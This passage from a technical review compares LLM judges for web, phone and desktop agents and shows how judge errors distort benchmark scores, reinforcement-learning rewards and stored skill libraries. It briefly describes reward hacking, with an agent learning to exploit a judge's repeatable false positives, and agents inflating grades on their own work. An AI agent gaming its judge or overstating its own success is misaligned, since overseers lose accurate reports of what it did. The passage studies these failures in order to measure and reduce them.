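| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 83.5% | 8% | 31% | 80.5% |

Rosset and colleagues describe the gains from the newer model, GPT-5.2, as modest and conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its architecture. The results on the 140 runs support this conclusion. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge accepted far fewer failed runs but rejected many more successful ones, so its accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%. WebJudge's accuracy fell from 72% to 64% with the same change.

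The 106 runs are less favourable to their conclusion. The accuracy of WebVoyager's judge rose from 48% to 74%, and its kappa rose from 0.13 to 0.36, about half the distance to the Universal Verifier's 0.58. The remaining gap between the two in balanced accuracy is only 3.5 points, and because the set has 17 successes, accepting one more or one fewer of them changes the gap by about three points. The Universal Verifier was still much better at rejecting failures, accepting about 7 of the 89, while WebVoyager's judge accepted about 25.

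WebJudge became stricter with GPT-5.2 but no better at telling successes from failures. One likely reason is that WebJudge leaves out the agent's final message, so even a stronger model can't check it.

Rosset and colleagues also ran the Universal Verifier on older models, which allows a comparison with the same model on both sides. These are the results on the 140 runs:

| Judge model | Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Balanced accuracy |
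|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 36% | 12% | 76.0% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 72.5% |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 15% | 25% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager's judge | 10% | 44% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 0% | 28% | 86.0% |

On the same model, the Universal Verifier's balanced accuracy was 7.5 to 13 points higher. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 added 10 points to the Universal Verifier and 7.5 to WebVoyager's judge, so procedure and model had effects of similar size. The near-zero false positive rate required both improvements, since the Universal Verifier still accepted more than a third of the failures on GPT-4o. The comparison also favours the procedure, because Rosset and colleagues developed the Universal Verifier on these 140 runs.

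Better rubrics did not always make up for a weaker model. When GPT-4o scored runs against rubrics that GPT-5.2 had written, it judged 34% of failed runs successful, barely fewer than with its own rubrics. For o4-mini, the same change reduced the share from 15% to 7%. No experiment removed the screenshot selection or the double scoring, so it isn't clear which parts of the procedure produce the gain.

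### An AI agent designs the judge

Rosset and colleagues tested whether an AI agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, could design the judging procedure. They deleted all 2,000 lines of the judge's prompts but left the code, and gave the agent the human expert's design principles. The agent revised the prompts, ran the judge on the 140 runs and tried to raise kappa, undoing any change that increased the false positive rate. A second agent checked that the first was not copying test examples into the prompts.

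The agent's judge levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55 after roughly a day. The expert had reached about 0.7 in three weeks. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, although 0.55 is closer to 80% of 0.7.

The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual errors, while the expert looked for general rules. For example, when the judge failed runs over minor faults, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, the expert wrote a rule separating these from critical ones. Because the agent had the principles and the code, much of the gap probably came from such judgments about what should count as failure.

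When the agent started from the expert's prompts instead, it improved on the expert's best result. Its most useful change was to give the rubric score to the model call that decides the outcome. That call then had to name a specific critical fault before failing a run that scored 95% or higher. Some of the improvement may be chance, because kappa varied from 0.64 to 0.71 between repeats with identical prompts. The agent also tuned the judge on the same runs used to score it.

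### A plain prompt on phone runs

Wang and colleagues' baseline is much simpler than the Universal Verifier. It makes one call, with each sampled screenshot placed beside the action it belongs to. Five short guidelines tell the judge to:

- assess the result rather than the route;
- use all the evidence;
- accept that the agent may finish partway through;
- allow for mistakes the agent corrected;
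- look for signs such as ticked boxes and confirmation messages.

The prompt also warns against being too strict or too lenient. The table gives the accuracy of all 30 combinations of method and model on MobileJudgeBench.

| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 90.9% | 90.8% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 84.9% |
| AgentRewardBench | 89.3% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
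| SPA-Bench | 89.8% | 90.6% | 84.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| AndroidArena | 87.7% | 88.2% | 79.0% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| A3, required states | 83.7% | 78.1% | 81.3% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
| A3, final state | 83.8% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 78.1% |

The baseline was the most accurate method with three of the five models and within 1.2 points of the best with the other two. To compare the influence of method and model, Wang and colleagues split each accuracy into parts:

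$$a_{ij} = \mu + m_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *m* is the effect of method *i*, *b* is the effect of model *j*, and *e* is the remainder specific to that pairing. The share of the variation due to method is the sum of the squared method effects over all 30 cells, divided by the sum of the squared deviations from *μ*.

| Methods included | Share due to method | Share due to model | Remainder |
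|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Without the two A3 methods | 11% | 49% | 40% |

Leaving out the two weakest methods reverses the result. Wang and colleagues chose the excluded methods based on their performance, so they treat the second row as a sensitivity check, not the main finding. The shares describe this set of judges and would change with a wider or narrower range of methods or models. The remainder is also large. GPT-5-mini was 14 points more accurate with the baseline than with A3's final-state method, while for Qwen2.5-VL-72B the difference was about four points.

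The grid gives good evidence that a poor procedure can make a capable model judge less accurately, but little evidence that a more elaborate procedure works better than a simple one that shows the model most of the run.

### Checking a run milestone by milestone

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, report stronger support for better procedures. Their judge divides the work among four roles. A selector picks the steps that matter and states what each should have achieved. A verifier checks each milestone against the screenshots before and after the step. A reviewer looks for missing milestones and weak evidence, and can send the work back for revision. The last role reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

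Agents often fail at a step and then recover, so the judge needs a separate model call for the final verdict. When Li and colleagues instead required a run to pass every milestone, the judge accepted only 5% of successful runs.

All eight models tested judged 1,409 runs from phones, desktops and the web more accurately with OS-Themis than with either of two simpler procedures. Average accuracy was 81.6% with OS-Themis, 73.9% when the model was given the last two screenshots, and 62.8% when it checked one screen after another until one seemed to meet the goal. With OS-Themis, accuracy still ranged from 71.5% for GPT-5-mini to 88.0% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

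Wang and colleagues' calculation, applied to these 24 accuracies, attributes about 56% of the variation to procedure and 35% to the model. Without GPT-5-mini, the least accurate model, the shares are 82% and 9%. The phone results are similarly sensitive to two weak methods.

Neither method compared with OS-Themis shows the model a whole run in one call. GPT-5-mini accepted 3% of successful runs when it saw only the last two screenshots and 45% with OS-Themis, but 95% with the plain phone baseline. The baseline was tested on different runs, and Li and colleagues took their labels from scripts. When Wan and colleagues had people recheck 71 disputed runs from this same collection, the people agreed with a model judge more often than with the scripts. Still, OS-Themis probably leads partly because the alternatives were weak.

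### Changing the model in several procedures

*VeriCUA* tests four procedures with two Gemini models on OSReward's hard subset. CUAJudge derives a checklist from the task and checks it in one call. OS-Themis is run in a reduced form that uses only two calls.

| Judge | Accuracy: Gemini 3 Flash | Accuracy: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Balanced accuracy: Flash | Balanced accuracy: Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSReward's single call | 57.0% | 61.6% | 65.2% | 61.6% |
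| CUAJudge | 63.4% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 58.4% |
| OS-Themis, reduced | 65.7% | 66.1% | 63.2% | 61.1% |
| VeriCUA | 70.4% | 73.1% | 68.3% | 69.2% |

The larger model raised balanced accuracy only for VeriCUA, and by less than a point. On live AndroidWorld phones, each judge tested got one or two more of 74 verdicts right with the larger model, while switching from the plain judge to VeriCUA added nine correct verdicts. The gain from switching comes partly from better evidence, because VeriCUA could also inspect the phone's files and databases.

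Changing the model can improve accuracy more than changing the procedure. Claude Opus 4.8, using OSReward's single call, had a balanced accuracy of 69.7% on the hard runs, slightly above VeriCUA on either Gemini model. On all the OSReward runs, it reached 90.0%, compared with 86.3% for VeriCUA on Gemini 3 Flash. These results suggest that a good procedure can make a cheaper model almost as accurate as a leading one on hard runs, but not more accurate.

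On OSReward runs, VeriCUA used about ten times as many tokens as three simpler judges combined. But running a single-call judge ten times did not produce the same gain. It reached 58.5% accuracy on the hard runs, while VeriCUA with a reduced budget reached 68.7%.

### What could reconcile the findings

Run length explains part of the disagreement. Almost every phone run fits within the baseline's limit of 48 screenshots, so selecting evidence can add little. Selection should matter more on longer runs, such as Lù and colleagues' recordings, which have a median of 121 steps. On the main set, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 12 points higher when it worked as a coding agent than when it received each recording in one call. But Qwen 3.6 27B's was 7 points lower as a coding agent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed. Selecting evidence helps only if the model selects well. The software around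 the model matters too, since moving GPT-5.5 from one coding agent to another changed its score by 3.7 points.

A judge's accuracy also depends partly on how well its instructions match the rules behind the labels. The Universal Verifier's prompts contain the same strict rules about unsupported claims and side effects that Rosset and colleagues' annotators followed. WebVoyager's judge is told to believe an answer that no screenshot mentions, so it will get some of those runs wrong with any model. The phone baseline may have a similar advantage, because the team that wrote its guidelines also organised the labelling. In OSReward, Sun and colleagues fail an agent that gives a correct answer without obtaining or checking it in the environment, and their judging prompt contains that rule. Their single-call judge on Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as VeriCUA on the full set.

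The teams also tried to reduce different errors. Rosset and colleagues put false positives first, while Wang and colleagues asked for balance. Li and colleagues measured the effect of such a choice by adding a reviewer that searches for faults. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.0%, but the published figures imply that the share of failures accepted fell from about 15% to 6%, while the share of successes rejected rose from 12% to 18%. For someone who cares mainly about false positives, this is a major improvement, even though accuracy barely changed.

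A fairer test would give the Universal Verifier and the plain baseline the same written definition of success, then test both with several models on short and long runs that neither team had used for development. Comparing their false positive rates at equal recall would show whether one judges better or is only stricter.

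## What judge errors do to scores, training and stored skills

Changing the judge can move an agent's reported success rate by 20 percentage points even when the agent's actions are the same. When researchers train on the judge's verdicts, or an agent stores accepted runs to reuse later, one wrong verdict can affect many later runs.

### Reported success rates

Rosset and colleagues scored the same runs with each benchmark's own judge and with the Universal Verifier.

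| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier: process | Universal Verifier: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

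GPT-5's WebVoyager score drops from 90.6% with the benchmark's own judge to 71.0% with the Universal Verifier, because the benchmark's judge accepted about 124 of the 172 runs (72%) that the Universal Verifier rejected. GPT-5's lead over Fara-7B also grows, from 16 points with WebVoyager's judge to 33 points with the Universal Verifier's outcome verdict.

The true rate for GPT-5 may not be 71.0% either, since the Universal Verifier rejected 31% of Fara-7B's successes on the 106 human-labelled runs. It almost certainly rejects a smaller share of GPT-5's successes, because a judge that rejected 31% of them would accept only 69% of runs, less than 71.0%, even if every run had succeeded. The 31% figure therefore can't be used directly to correct GPT-5's score.

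Lù and colleagues compared judged scores with human labels, using their GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree.

| Agent | WebArena: people | WebArena: judge | WebArena: scripts | WorkArena++: people | WorkArena++: judge | WorkArena++: scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% | 18.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
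| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% | 13.8% | 14.9% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% | 9.2% | 5.8% | 3.5% |

On WebArena, the judge ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, as the scripts did, although GPT-4o's true success rate was 9.0 points higher. The judge overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19.3 points and GPT-4o's by 7.7, which put Qwen2.5-VL ahead by 2.6 points. With about 78 runs per agent, that lead is only about two runs. On WorkArena++, the judge gave different scores to two agents that people had rated equal.

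If the judge's recall was 89% for both agents, as it was on WebArena overall, it accepted about 34% of Qwen2.5-VL's failures and 21% of GPT-4o's. The judge was also GPT-4o, so a preference for its own model can't explain this reversal. Run length may contribute to such differences. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges' recall was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of runs but 18% to 48% on the longest. Correcting each agent's score with error rates measured on the other agents left scores that ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low.

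Newer models have not removed the problem. Browser Use, a company that sells browser agents, tested 11 judge models on 104 finished runs by an agent built on GPT-5.5. Zunic reports in *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark* that the agent's success rate was 83.7% according to the most lenient judge and 62.5% according to the strictest. All 11 judges agreed on 57 runs, accepting 48 and rejecting 9, but they split on the other 47. This is the company's own test, and it measures how much the judges differ without showing which of them is right.

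Some of those disagreements were about what counted as success. In one task, the agent had to open a recommended "space" on a website and report a top contributor's follower count. The recommendations were behind a login, so the agent used a public space instead. Five judges accepted the run and six rejected it, although they all saw the same evidence.

The company's judge was more consistent when asked for a percentage instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Across four repeats that differed only in a setting that shouldn't matter, the pass rate varied by 20 points, while the average score varied by half a point. Zunic recommends taking the median of three such scores, but acknowledges that this makes a judge consistent without making it correct.

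A ranking can also depend on how scores are combined. In the same company's tests, Claude Opus beat Grok on 44 tasks by an average of 12.3 points, while Grok won 28 tasks by an average of 26.7. Grok therefore leads on average score, even though Opus won more tasks.

In two other benchmarks, changing the judge did not change the agents' ranking. In *WorldBench* (2026), pass rates moved by at most 2.4 points on the two types of check that needed a judge. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge lowered Claude Opus 4.8's completion score from 78.4% to 67.9%, but the three agents stayed in the same order on all six measures.

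### Which judges rank agents correctly

Wang and colleagues measured this with their 30 phone judges. They split the runs into 24 groups, one for each combination of four agent models and six benchmarks, and ranked the groups by success rate, using either human verdicts or those of each judge. They then tested which measures of a judge's quality predicted how closely its ranking matched the human one.

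The table gives rank correlations across the 30 judges. In the middle column, 1 would mean that judges with higher scores on the given measure always ranked the groups better. In the last column, a more negative number means a stronger link between higher scores and more accurate estimates of success rates.

| Measure of the judge | Correlation with correct ranking | Correlation with error in success rates |
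|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | −0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | −0.79 |
| Recall | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.22 |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high. Precision alone predicted neither result, because a judge can raise its precision by rejecting every doubtful run, including many successes. AndroidArena's method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 91.1% but a recall of 66.9%, and its ranking had the lowest correlation with the human ranking, 0.69. SPA-Bench's method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the lowest precision, 73.3%, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.92. Its success rates were still wrong by an average of 17 points, so it was a poor judge for reporting scores.

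The top three measures are too close to rank because their confidence intervals overlap heavily. The 24 groups differ in both tasks and agents, so a judge gets some credit for recognizing that one benchmark is harder than another. A leaderboard usually compares agents on the same tasks, where the differences may be smaller. This experiment is good evidence against choosing a judge by precision alone, but weaker evidence that a judge with a high F1 can tell two similar agents apart.

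### Training on a judge's verdicts

Wang and colleagues also trained the same small agent, UI-TARS-7B, on AndroidWorld's easy tasks, separately with each of four sources of reward. These were AndroidWorld's scripts and the simple phone baseline running on three different models. The training method was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at a task (here eight) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scripts then scored every trained agent.

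| Reward source | Accuracy | Best result, easy tasks | Best result, all 116 tasks | Final result, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Judge on GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| Judge on GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Judge on Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Agents trained with more accurate rewards performed better. But the scripts provided both the training reward and the final score, so an agent that learned to satisfy a mistaken script would have benefited from the mistake in both. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the script result as an upper bound.

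The judges built on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were equally accurate but made different errors. Qwen's precision was 80.2%, compared with 93.7% for GPT-5.2, so Qwen rewarded more failed runs. The agent trained with the GPT-5.2 judge scored 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks, which fits the idea that false positives harm training more than false negatives do.

Wang and colleagues call this comparison only suggestive because it depends on choosing each agent's best checkpoint, a version saved during training. At the final checkpoint, the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full set. At their best checkpoints, they differed by 1.5 points on the full set, or only about five of 348 test attempts. The reported computing time also implies a single training run for each reward source, so chance could explain the difference.

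*ZeroGUI* reaches the same view of false positives from its own training experiments. It explains this by saying that an agent learns what to repeat from a positive reward but gets less specific guidance from a negative one. Its judge can therefore require all of several verdicts to be positive before rewarding a run.

Random judge errors need not teach an agent the wrong behavior. If a judge's error rates are the same for every kind of run and its recall exceeds its false positive rate, the agent still gets more reward by succeeding more often, although the errors make the reward noisier and learning slower. Errors that the agent can repeat are more dangerous. If a judge always accepts runs that leave a product in the cart when the task was to buy it, stopping there gets the same reward as buying the product and takes fewer steps, so training can make this failure more common.

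Knowing a judge's average error rates may improve training a little. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) estimated these rates on separate runs and used them to correct the rewards. The reported success rates rose in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 8.5 points. The method assumes that the error rates stay roughly fixed, and it can't identify which accepted runs were failures.

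### Retries and supervision during a run

Andrade and colleagues tested what happens when an agent acts on a judge's feedback without retraining. In one experiment, an agent attempted VisualWebArena tasks using Reflexion, reflecting on each judged attempt before trying again. The judge and the agent both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The agent's success rate rose by up to 21 points after three rounds with verdicts from the benchmark's repaired scripts, which is roughly the most that better judging could add under this procedure. The agent soon stopped improving with the ordinary judge and gained very little. It gained up to 10.4 points with the two-step judge, which describes how to do the task before seeing the run. Agreement bias explains much of the difference, because an agent told that its failed attempt succeeded is unlikely to change its approach.

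In another experiment, the judge could intervene during the run. On VisualWebArena, it checked the work when the agent tried to stop, and it sent back written feedback if it judged the task unfinished. On OSWorld, it checked every five steps.

| Supervision | VisualWebArena success | OSWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 22% |
| Ordinary judge | 46% | 24% |
| Two-step judge | 54% | 27% |

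Part of the two-step judge's gain may come from making the agent work longer. On VisualWebArena, the agent used 2.2 times as many tokens with the two-step judge as it did unsupervised, and 1.5 times as many with the ordinary judge. Giving every agent the same number of extra attempts would help separate the effect of better verdicts from that of more work.

False negatives did little damage in this setting. The two-step judge wrongly rejected successful work on 7.4% of VisualWebArena tasks, but only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure. After a rejection, the agent could check its work, keep its answer and stop again. The ordinary judge approved flawed work on 30% of the tasks, and the agent got no further chance to fix it.

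In a robot simulation, the ordinary judge even seemed to lower the success rate. The robot had to insert a hook into a base and then hang a tool on it. It completed both parts in 24% of trials without a judge, 16% with the ordinary judge and 32% with the two-step judge. The ordinary judge helped the robot complete at least one part more often (78% of trials against 68% without a judge), but then prompted too few new plans to finish the job. Each condition had only 50 trials, so the robot completed both parts in just four fewer trials with the ordinary judge than without a judge, and four more with the two-step judge.

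### How wrong skills accumulate

Suppose an agent with a skill library like Voyager's makes 1,000 attempts, of which 300 succeed. A judge that accepts 45% of failures and rejects 24% of successes stores

$$0.45 \times 700 = 315 \text{ wrong skills}, \qquad 0.76 \times 300 = 228 \text{ right ones}$$

One judge stores 315 wrong skills and 228 right ones, so more than half of its library is wrong. A second judge, which accepts 8% of failures and rejects 31% of successes, stores 56 wrong skills and 207 right ones. That is 259 fewer wrong skills than the first judge stores, and 21 fewer right ones.

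This calculation assumes that each attempt produces one skill, that the skill is right if the run succeeded and wrong if it failed, and that nobody tests the skills later. It also assumes that the error rates hold for this agent. The rates come from different sets of runs in Rosset and colleagues' work, so the table adds the missing pair for each judge.

| Judge | Source of error rates | Wrong skills | Right skills | Share wrong |
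|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge on GPT-4o | 140 runs | 315 | 228 | 58% |
| WebVoyager's judge on GPT-4o | 106 runs | 420 | 264 | 61% |
| Universal Verifier on GPT-5.2 | 140 runs, used to develop it | 7 | 204 | 3% |
| Universal Verifier on GPT-5.2 | 106 runs | 56 | 207 | 21% |

Reusing skills makes the difference larger. If Voyager drew its five skills for a new task at random, all five would be right about 1% of the time with the library that has 315 wrong skills, and about 30% of the time with the one that has 56. Voyager doesn't actually retrieve skills at random, and a program need not use all five, but a program that calls several stored skills can fail if any one of them is wrong.

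Stored scores can compound the problem. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, study agents that grade their own past work and store the grades with it. Suppose an agent chooses memories with probability proportional to

$$e^{Q/T}$$

where *Q* is the stored grade and *T* controls how strongly the agent favours high grades. If *T* is 0.5, a wrong memory graded 0.8 instead of 0 gets about five times the weight. Even if the agent ignores grades when choosing memories, it may trust a highly graded mistake more once it has retrieved it.

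On a test of writing database queries, self-graded memory raised the agent's accuracy from 52.4% to 54.0% despite its flaws, and accuracy reached 56.9% when a separate check lowered suspicious grades. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that the check helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the original grader, so a stronger model that makes the same mistakes may not be enough.

The damage can also be modest. In *HyperSkill* (2026), a GPT-4o agent that judged its own runs kept 88% to 97% of the success rate it reached when its runs were judged against correct answers. The agent retrieves several related skills together, which may dilute the effect of a wrong one. Testing skills before storing them is another safeguard. *GRASP* (2026) compares and tests several proposed changes to a skill library, and limits how much they may reduce existing performance. Without these steps, agents that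 wrote skills did no better than agents with none.

### When a false negative costs more

A false positive usually does more harm than a false negative, because a wrong skill stays in the library, while the agent can retry a task after a false negative. In the worked example, the agent needs 4.4 attempts per correct skill stored with the lenient judge and 4.8 with the strict judge, so the strict judge's extra false negatives add only about 0.4 attempts per correct skill.

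The balance depends on the agent's success rate and the cost of each error. If the agent's success rate is *s*, a wrong skill costs *c*₁ and a lost right skill costs *c*₂, the strict judge is the better choice when

$$0.37(1-s)c_1 > 0.07s\,c_2$$

The lenient judge's false positive rate is 0.37 higher than the other judge's, and its false negative rate is 0.07 lower. If the agent succeeds on 30% of attempts, the lenient judge is preferable only when losing a correct skill does more than 12 times as much harm as storing a wrong one. If the two errors are equally harmful, the lenient judge is preferable only when the agent succeeds on more than about 84% of attempts.

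False negatives also matter more when successes are rare and expensive. Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task, and GRPO samples attempts in groups of eight. About 34% of groups contain at least one success, but a judge that rejects half of all successes accepts at least one in only about 18% of groups. If the judge correctly rejects every failure, the agent learns nothing from the remaining groups, because all eight attempts get the same reward.

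A later test can also make false negatives worse than false positives. If a quick, reliable test will remove wrong skills before anyone uses them, a lenient judge wastes some testing, while a strict one may discard a success that took hours to produce. In a real online shop, a false negative can do direct harm, because an agent told that its completed purchase failed might buy the product again.
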